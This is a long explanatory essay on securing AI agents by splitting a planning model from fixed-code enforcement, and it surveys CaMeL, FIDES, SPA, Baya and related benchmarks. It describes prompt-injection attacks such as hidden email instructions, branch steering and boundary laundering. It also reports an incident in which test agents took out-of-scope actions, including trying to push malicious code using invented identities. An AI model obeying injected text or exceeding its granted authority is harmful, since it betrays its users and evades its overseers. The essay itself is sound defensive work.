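# Separating planning from enforcement in AI agents: how a planning model passes down limited authority and fixed code enforces it

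## Planners, executors and authority in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools through which it can act, such as a mailbox search, a file editor, a command line or a payment service. People often let an agent use their own accounts, so when the model makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it, the resulting request looks to the mail server or bank like an ordinary one from the account's owner. Some designs address this problem by separating planning from enforcement. A language model plans the task and proposes how much authority each part needs, while ordinary code, which calls no model, allows or denies each action by fixed rules. The design of this code draws heavily on computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s, which dealt with human users sharing one large machine.

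### The agent loop and prompt injection

In the standard pattern, known as ReAct (for reasoning and acting), a single model decides every step. It reads the user's request and a list of tools, then writes a tool call, a structured request to run an operation with given arguments. The surrounding program runs the operation and appends the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before each output. The model then reads the whole context again and writes the next call, and so on until it writes an answer.

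The context grows with each tool call, and *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) quantifies this growth. If the standing instructions take c tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and each tool result adds k more, turn i sends c + ik tokens to the model, and the total over n turns grows with n²k. At about 1,000 tokens per result, a task with 7 tool calls sends roughly 63,000 tokens in total, and one with 18 calls sends roughly 250,000.

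A more serious problem than cost is that the user's request and the tool results sit in the same context, and nothing forces the model to treat them differently. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent asked to summarise the most recent email from Alice and draft a reply. Suppose an attacker has got into Alice's account and sent a message ending with an instruction for any assistant reading it to find the user's latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. The agent searches the mailbox, and the program adds the whole message to the context. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it writes a second search and then a call to the send tool. Both calls are well formed and run under the user's credentials, so the mail server has no basis for refusing them. The agent then writes the summary and the draft,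 so the user sees the requested task completed.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in untrusted data (content that an outsider may have written) as if the user had given them. Telling the model in its standing instructions to ignore hidden instructions doesn't reliably stop this, because the warning is only more text in the same context and the model may not comply on a given turn. Guerin and Guerin cite an evaluation by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence broke all twelve model-level defences they tried.

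### Planner, executor and enforcement layer

The alternative separates three jobs that the loop combines. A planner, which is a model, breaks the task into steps and proposes what authority each step needs. An executor carries out the steps. An enforcement layer sits between the executor and the tools. It is code that allows or denies actions by fixed rules, without calling a model.

For the email task, the planner might propose three steps (fetch Alice's newest message, summarise it, save a draft) and request permission to read one message from one sender and write one draft. The executor may still follow the hidden paragraph and request the send tool, but the enforcement layer refuses because the plan has no permission to send. The attacker can still corrupt the summary or plant a false statement in the draft, but cannot get the password-reset email sent out.

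Xiang and colleagues describe nearly the same division, with an "orchestrator" that plans, an executor and a "policy enforcer". They add an approver that reviews the plan before anything runs. Their enforcer may be a program or a model, but a model that reads attacker-written text while judging an action can be tricked in the same way as the executor.

Designs differ most in what they use as the executor. Some use a plain interpreter, a program that runs the plan as written. Guerin and Guerin's system, KAIJU, comes close to this. Its planner writes a graph of tool calls with their dependencies, and a scheduler starts each call once the calls it depends on have finished. Where a call needs a value that isn't known yet, the planner writes a reference to it ("the version field from step 1's result") and the scheduler fills it in at run time, so the planner can use the value without reading it.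 Compiled code checks every call on four variables (scope, intent, impact and outside clearance). It hides its decisions from the model, which cannot tell a blocked tool from a broken one and so cannot work out the rules by testing them. KAIJU departs from a plain interpreter between batches of tool calls, when a model reads the results, judges them and adds further steps.

In the other layout, the executor is a second model. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), an example from work on reliability, uses one model to write a step-by-step plan and another to turn it into clicks and keystrokes on web pages. This system completed 53.94% of tasks on the WebArena-Lite benchmark. To make such a layout secure, the designer has to give the executor a grant, which is a record of what one holder may do, with which data, towards which destinations and within which limits. A person or a trusted policy issues the first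 grant of a task, called the root grant. Grants made from it for single steps or for subagents (agents started by another agent to do part of its task) may narrow its permissions but never widen them. This rule is called attenuation.

Malicious text cannot make an interpreter depart from its plan, but an interpreter also cannot adapt when a web page has changed. A model can adapt because the plan does not bind it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had a model write a plan, gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct executor, and checked whether the declared steps occurred in the declared order. On WebArena, a web navigation benchmark, they did in 42% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the other three benchmarks, although the detailed results go as low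 as 12% for one model on software repair tasks. Executors followed longer plans less often, and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they almost never kept to a plan of eight steps or more.

Oota and colleagues then replaced the generic executor with ones whose control flow imposed the plan's structure. The share of tasks completed rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark. These results measure reliability, not security. The check on the ordinary executor ignored any extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent that fetched Alice's email, forwarded the password-reset message, and went on to the summary would have passed.

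### What the split does for reliability

Before security became a concern, agent developers had another reason to separate planning from execution. A planner that does not have to read raw tool output should keep better track of the task. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, relies on this by giving its orchestrating model only a subagent's result, not the intermediate work.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *HyMem*. Its planner sends an instruction to an executor that starts with a fresh context. The executor calls tools, removes navigation text and duplicates from the results, and returns a short structured message with findings, evidence, sources, status and remaining gaps. The system then deletes the raw output. Wang and colleagues compared this with the ordinary loop on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions, and on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus,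 which tests research over a fixed collection of documents.

| Model | Benchmark | ReAct loop | HyMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | GAIA | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | BrowseComp-Plus | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GAIA | 11.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 32.0% | 25.3% |

With the stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, the gain on BrowseComp-Plus came almost entirely from the hardest third of the questions, where success rose from 14% to 30%. The weaker model, Qwen3-32B, had a large gain on GAIA, but this partly reflects a poor baseline, since the model scored 18.9% there with no agent framework. On BrowseComp-Plus its success rate fell, mostly on easy questions, where it dropped from 70% to 48%. A plausible explanation is that a weak model writes poor instructions and summaries, and the split makes it depend on both. HyMem also adds a separate reasoning module and a structured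 memory, and removing the reasoning module lowered success, so hiding the tool output does not explain the whole difference.

Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) reports on 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts across five models. With a planner, agents solved 45 of them at least once. However, that count pools every combination of planner, executor and plan format, nearly 200 attempts per task, so some of the 45 may owe more to the extra attempts than to planning. The best single combination solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once.

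Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, found a case where splitting hurt. Sompalle compared a single GPT-4o agent with a version that put planning, execution and memory on separate servers, using 15 tool-use tasks per setting and from 6 to 25 distractors. Both finished every task. With few distractors, the single agent chose tools and arguments better (8.08 against 7.12 out of 10 for argument accuracy), perhaps because it could use the raw trace of its own work as scratch paper. As distractors increased, the single agent's run time grew 3.24 times and the split version's only 1.38 times. Sompalle takes this as evidence in favor of separation at scale. But the split version was so much slower to begin with that it still took longer with 25 distractors, at 260 seconds against 231.

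The case that separating the planner from the executor improves reliability is decent for long, cluttered tasks with a capable model, and weak elsewhere. A designer who adopts the split for security should not count on reliability gains to offset its overhead.

### The security case and its older sources

Separating the planner from the executors has two security benefits. First, untrusted data cannot redirect a planner that never reads it. Dual-model designs rely on this by having one model plan while a second model, which has no tools, reads content written by outsiders. Second, an attacker who takes control of an executor gains only the authority granted to that executor.

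*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Two of their other principles matter as much for agents. Fail-safe defaults means the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, because a missing permission quickly shows up as a refusal, while a missing prohibition lets something through and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object.

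The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the US Air Force. The panel behind the study was worried about a malicious user who has a legitimate account on a shared machine and can run any program on it. An agent that has read a hostile email is in a similar position, because it is properly logged in but may be acting for someone else. The monitor checks each reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The study found that GCOS III, an operating system of the day, failed the last requirement because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

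A language model falls much further short of that test, because nobody can examine one and establish that it will refuse correctly in all cases. This is the main argument for keeping models out of the enforcement layer. The same reasoning applies to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Designers want to keep this base small, but including a model makes it enormous.

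Checking every access is still not enough if the check ignores which authority a program is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had a licence to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The check worked as designed, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given write.

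Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not supply one.

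The email agent is also a confused deputy. Its authority comes from the user and some of its instructions come from the attacker, but a check on whether the agent may send mail passes in either case. Unlike the agent, Hardy's compiler kept the purpose of each write distinct and only lacked a way to express it. A language model may not keep its sources apart at all, so capabilities help only if something outside the model determines which ones it holds at each step.

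### Plans and policies

A plan sets out the steps an agent intends to take, and a policy determines which steps are allowed. Xiang and colleagues define a step as a triple e = (a, I, O) of an action, its inputs and its outputs, and a plan as a sequence or, more generally, a graph of steps. Their policy is a function π that takes a step and the history so far and returns 1 if the step may go ahead. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, defining a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a formula that the resulting run either satisfies or does not.

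Under this definition, a policy specifies a set of permitted plans, most of which nobody would want. The policy for the email task lets an agent read Alice's message and then save a rude draft. It also lets the agent do nothing. Policies can depend on context as well as on the action. For example, one that Xiang and colleagues adapt from an existing system allows the agent to create a calendar event if the user trusts all the attendees.

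Plans and policies are easy to confuse because the same model often writes both, and because a strict designer can turn the plan into the policy by denying every step not in it. This gives the tightest control, but the work stops when something unexpected happens. A looser policy lets the agent change course, but an attacker can exploit that flexibility.

### Permission and assigned work

A policy can also allow far more than the job requires, even when no attacker is involved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions outside the assigned task, aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project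 and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where they ran. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools. The challenge was hard, some prompts wrongly implied that no solution existed within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI cautions that the events were few and happened under unusual conditions, with the developers' misuse filters off, and that it cannot yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. It also notes that some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

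*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The term fits because the models were assigned to solve a challenge with some downloaded tools but had technical permission to use the open internet. AISI had relied on the models' own judgment to stay within the assignment. Its response is to build finer network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

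A narrower grant of authority would probably have stopped the worst of it. Code can allow downloads from a software repository while refusing to create accounts, post messages or propose changes there, and a short list of permitted destinations would have excluded the anonymity network that one agent used to get around restrictions. Limits on purpose are harder to enforce. A rule that checks requests can't distinguish an agent that downloads a project to use it from one that downloads it to study how to attack it, because both make the same request.

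## Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

Most designs that keep untrusted data away from the planner derive from Willison's (2023) blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The design assumes the quarantined model may "go rogue at any moment".

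Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between the privileged and quarantined models. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it back to the privileged model.

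Willison called this solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and it fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The post did not mention that the quarantined model's answer may also be false. If an attacker has changed Bob's address in the text that model searches, the privileged model will send the document meant for Bob to the attacker without having read anything hostile.

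### CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which addresses that gap. In CaMeL the privileged model writes the whole plan at once from the user's request, instead of working step by step. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. To get a fact from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the type of value it should return. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as the basis for its method of proving properties of a plan before it runs.

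The interpreter also gives every value two tags, which record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny with a reason. CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and give their holder no right to do anything.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team chat channel and tell him when the meeting starts. In an example adapted from Nikolaou and colleagues, the privileged model might write:

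```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address?", messages, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="The meeting is at 3pm")
```

An attacker who can post in the channel has two options. The first is to post an instruction telling any assistant to search the mailbox for password-reset emails and forward them. The quarantined model reads this and may well try to follow it, but it has no tools and can only return an email address. The program contains no line that searches the mailbox, so no search happens. The planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions, a property that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls control flow integrity.

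The attacker can instead send a message that contains no instruction, such as "Bob here, I've changed my address", followed by the attacker's own address. The quarantined model extracts that address, and fixed control flow alone would not stop the program from sending its planned message there. But the tag on `address` records the chat channel as the source, so a policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources denies the call.

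The same policy also denies the call when there is no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. A tag records only where a value came from, so the policy cannot check whether the address is correct. For the call to go through, the user would have to confirm the address or keep it in a contact list that the policy trusts. Agents complete fewer tasks when designers turn such policies on because the policies block legitimate calls like this one.

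The tag for permitted readers deals with a different leak. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an injection in a dual-model agent can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on everything in the query, including secrets. If a program gives the quarantined model an attacker's email together with the user's account number and asks for a summary, the summary may contain the number in a disguised form. Any later step that sends the summary would then send the number too. With tags, the summary inherits the account number's restriction to the user, so a policy can block sending it to anyone else.

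Dongol also defines what counts as a leak. The definition compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but uses a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the reference agent. For example, a user might let an assistant send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant is secure even if a hidden instruction makes it send the calendar, because a genuine request would have obtained the same calendar. It is not secure if it also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it add the code to the reply. The definition requires a fixed plan, since without one there is no reference agent to run. It does not cover attacks that do harm without leaking anything, and a system that denies every call satisfies it trivially.

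### Leaks that CaMeL's tags miss

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two flaws in CaMeL's tracking. The first involves branches that do not run. CaMeL refuses a program that emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But a program can route the secret through two variables, A and B, that both start out true:

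1. If the balance exceeds the threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is still true, set B to false.
3. If B is still true, email the outsider.

If the balance is high, the assignment in step 2 does not run, so the interpreter does not mark B as depending on a secret. It then treats step 3 as harmless and lets the email go out. When the email arrives, the outsider can infer that the balance is high.

The other flaw is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that CaMeL uses to rerun failed programs. This loop doesn't track data flow. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each rerun may reveal one bit, and enough reruns reveal the whole secret.

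An attacker would struggle to use the first flaw directly, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's text and would have to produce the leaking pattern by accident. Still, the flaw means that CaMeL's tags do not guarantee what they appear to. Garby and colleagues built a replacement language in which every value carries a label through every operation. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking system, that the labels track every information flow except what an observer can infer from a program failing to finish.

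An agent written in this language let through two attacks in 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. With its policies on, CaMeL completed half as many.

### FIDES and the use of variables

A program written in advance has to anticipate every case. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that instead keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides from its planner the parts of a tool result that would make the planner's context untrusted or more confidential.

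Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When two texts are combined, only readers permitted to see both may read the result. If A, B and C may read one text and B, C and D the other, only B and C may read the combination. The planner's context also has a label. After each tool call, code compares the label of each field in the result with the context's label. The code shows the planner any field that would leave the context's label unchanged and replaces the rest with variable names. For example, a planner that fetches three emails might see their timestamps, but only a variable name such as #read_emails_0.body in place of the text.

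Before an important tool call, code checks that the planner chose the call in a trusted context and that everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. Each argument keeps its own labels, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it regardless of what the data contain. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data independent, and so is summarising them first, as long as the quarantined model writes the summary. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is not, because the planner needs information from the emails to determine whether to create the event.

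In FIDES, the planner can handle that case by asking the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and restricting the answer to yes or no. If the planner reads a yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar call without reading. An attacker can force a false yes and choose the details of the event, but cannot fit an instruction into one bit. CaMeL would cover the same case with a branch written beforehand, so planning step by step helps mainly on tasks where content has to change the plan.

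Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o, using an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. With no policy checks, an ordinary agent let through 152 injections and FIDES let through 21, because nothing stopped its planner from opening the variables. With checks on, both let through none. The protection therefore comes from the checks, and hiding text in variables mostly determines how much useful work the agent can still do:

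| Tasks completed, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the checks lower an ordinary agent's score only a little, while FIDES still has to manage variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose fewer points. But some failures will remain with any model, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

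The clean security result is partly due to how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injections targeted it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data would not have a list of attacks to work from. They also did not test the restricted yes-or-no queries, which are FIDES's most distinctive way of handling tasks that depend on data.

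A task can continue after a call is blocked if a person approves the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces Prudentia, a system built on FIDES, and measures how often agents have to ask for approval. Agents that tracked labels needed a person only for calls that failed a policy, which cut requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with an ordinary agent, at the same completion rate. Prudentia improved further on FIDES. Fewer requests may also make each one more useful, since Willison expected users who face constant prompts to click "OK" on everything.

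### SPA and plans across several requests

An assistant that remembers earlier work can also carry an attack from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches a supplier's invoice on Monday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay yesterday's invoice. If the planner then reads the stored invoice, it also reads the hidden instruction.

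SPA stores each result as a value, its labels, and a description for later planners. The description gives the value's format, what it represents, the purpose of the step that produced it, and the request it came from. An attacker cannot insert text into the description through a tool's output, because the planner writes the wording before any tool runs. On Tuesday the planner identifies Monday's invoice from its description and adds a step to retrieve it. The interpreter loads the invoice with its original labels, so a payment tool that requires a trusted account number will still reject one taken from the invoice.

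Plans in SPA are lists in JSON, a plain data format, with only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. They cannot contain arithmetic or free-form code, so a checker can follow the labels through both sides of every branch before any tool runs. Values set inside a branch also stay there, which seems to rule out the two-variable leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. If a plan fails the check, the request ends and the planner cannot try again, because repeated revisions could let hostile data influence the plan.

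To test this, Girrens and Wang rewrote AgentDojo's 97 tasks as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. They ran 949 attacks per configuration with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. On the original single-request tasks, label checks reduced attack success from 0.4% to 0.0% and utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. On the conversations, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and utility from 62.5% to 35.3%. The benchmark counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan, which would account for the whole 0.2%.

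The label checks lowered utility by 24 points and stopped four attacks out of 949. That result is a poor measure of their value, because the benchmark's attacks consist mostly of instructions, which the fixed plan already blocks. The labels are meant to guard against false data, such as the account number on the invoice, and the benchmark barely tests that.

The test is also weak evidence on whether planners need protection from stored values. When Girrens and Wang let the planner read those values, with label checks off, attack success rose only to 0.6%, but they acknowledge that the attack is a weak test of delayed injection. The results are more informative about usefulness. When an earlier request had stored a result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them, even though the planner never saw the value.

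### Web pages and computer screens

Fixed plans suit tools that do the same thing on every call, such as a tool that sends email. A click at a given point on a screen, however, might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Since the planner cannot see the screen, it writes branches for everything that might be there, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice covering the page. Its plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan never ran. CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches.

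On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Foerster and colleagues left out data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. This exposes the system to an attack they call branch steering. For example, an attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan already has a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the program clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. Checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code, or consulting a second model, can catch some of these tricks, but Foerster and colleagues built attacks that target the weak points of both.

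In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe Baya, a system whose planner uses a hand-built set of documented operations for each website instead of clicks. Some operations call the site's own programming interface, and others drive a browser behind the scenes where no interface exists. The documentation for each operation lists its input and output types, preconditions, effects and possible errors.

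A coding agent in a sandbox, with no access to the site, writes a Python program from these operations and tests it against mock responses. A separate process then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the coding agent gets an error message and may revise the program up to three times. This is looser than SPA's single attempt, and it is safe only if the error messages never contain anything outsiders wrote on the site.

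Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 tasks across three models on WebArena Verified, a corrected version of the WebArena benchmark. A ReAct agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. Here the secure design also completed more tasks on average, although its lead over the better ReAct agent ranged from 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Chow and colleagues suggest that models are good at writing whole programs from well-described operations. The results of an earlier version of Baya, which wrote its plans in JSON, support this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 66.9% across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the version that writes code. SPA's easily checked format may similarly lead it to complete fewer tasks.

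Chow and colleagues tested Baya's security with WASP, a benchmark of injections in web pages, using 84 attack cases on two sites. No attack moved Baya even one step towards the attacker's goal. The ReAct agents took such a step in 16.2% of cases with the documented operations and 25.5% without. But attacks succeeded fully in only 5.6% of cases for one combination of model, site and agent, and in none for the others, so Baya had few completed attacks to prevent. Baya also does not try to stop false data from affecting the outcome. For example, a seller's page could trick the agent into buying a counterfeit without changing the program.

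### CaMeL with several agents

A CaMeL agent trusts its user's request. When one agent calls another, the second agent treats the caller as its user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* how an attacker can exploit this. They connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

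The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator's program built its request to the notification agent by joining the words "send this summary to Julie" to the text of the summary. The notification agent's planner treated all of it as its user's request and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents that has at least one untrusted tool and lets agents pass tool results to one another, some request lets outside text influence a planner.

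The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to a subagent into an instruction, which the subagent's planner reads, and a set of named values, which only the subagent's running program can open. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags as they pass between agents.

For the security test, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo account among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting:

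| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL separately in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and those that still succeeded did so through boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness would presumably succeed more often than these ready-made attacks did. The two newest models resisted almost all the attacks without any defence, so the benchmark is a weak test of what CaMeL adds for such models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, since participants in a large public competition found successful injections against every frontier model tested.

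They measured how CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL affected task completion on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. Over 112 tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. None of these tests used data policies, which would have lowered success further.

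### The cost of planning without looking

Unlike an agent in the ordinary loop, a CaMeL planner has to write code that parses a tool's result before the result exists, so it needs to know the output format in advance, including the names and types of the fields. AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench do not document these formats. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to write full descriptions for every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once. The original CaMeL tests also required such descriptions.

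That seems fair for a few dozen tools under one developer's control, but much less so for websites. Chow and colleagues found that the GitLab site in WebArena offers 1,028 operations without describing their responses. The shopping site marks product options as optional, but adding clothes to the cart fails unless the request gives a size and colour. The forum's interface covers only a third of its tasks. Someone has to fill these gaps by hand for each site and keep the descriptions current as the site changes.

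Knowing the format of a tool's result doesn't help a planner when the content is unexpected. Most of the failed tasks in the multi-agent tests failed because the planner committed to a plan too early, for instance when only a tool's result showed that an extra step was needed. In several others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. A model reading the reply might have noticed the mismatch, but the caller's program continued with the wrong data because its planner hadn't included a check.

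Writing and testing a program also takes time and money. Baya averaged $0.70 and 327 seconds per task, compared with $0.34 and 87 seconds for the ReAct agent with the same operations. Chow and colleagues expect that reusing programs for common tasks will narrow the gap, but they did not measure this.

How often these limits matter depends on what people ask for. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena in which 81% of tasks needed no model once the program was running, given complete site interfaces. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text but not to choose new steps. In AgentDojo, however, Costa and colleagues counted about 43% of banking and Slack tasks as dependent on what the data contain. A yes-or-no question or a branch written in advance can handle some of these, but not a request to open the latest email from the boss and follow its instructions, because the steps are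 in the email.

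## Who writes the root grant

People who could see the benchmark wrote the policies and labels used in the tests of CaMeL and FIDES. An agent in daily use gets only a sentence such as "pay the attached invoice". Before code can enforce limits on the task, someone or something has to turn that sentence into a root grant that lists tools, data and destinations.

Every later guarantee depends on the root grant, because attenuation and the enforcement layer hold agents to it without checking whether it matches what the user meant. If the grant lists an attacker's address as a permitted recipient, even correct code will send mail there. The grant can come from an administrator's template, a user's confirmation, a trusted program that follows a workflow schema, a model that reads only trusted inputs, or a model that revises its policy as tool results arrive.

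### Administrators' templates

An administrator usually writes one template per job role before any task exists, so text in an email or web page can't change it. But the template has to cover everything the role might need, so most tasks run with permissions they don't use.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this excess with tasks from six departments of an invented company and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Compared with an agent that held all 15 permissions, department templates reduced risk-weighted authority by only 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

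That figure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The combination withheld a necessary permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks, although Noyan had set 10% in advance as the most a company could tolerate. The small model is also easier to influence than the template, because anyone who can alter the task description can make the model grant more permissions. The template is supposed to limit the damage, but in the test it overruled the model on only two tasks, and both needed the permission it removed.

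Rules that ignore the task can be both too strict, like the policy that rejected Bob's real address, and too loose. Xiang and colleagues show that CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's payment tool is too loose because it requires the recipient to come from the user but doesn't restrict the amount. If the user asks the agent to "pay Joe back for the bouquet of flowers he bought at Store XYZ", the agent may look up the price online, where hidden text can inflate it, and the policy would still allow the payment.

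### The user's confirmation

Unlike an administrator, a user knows what the task is for, but users approve many actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

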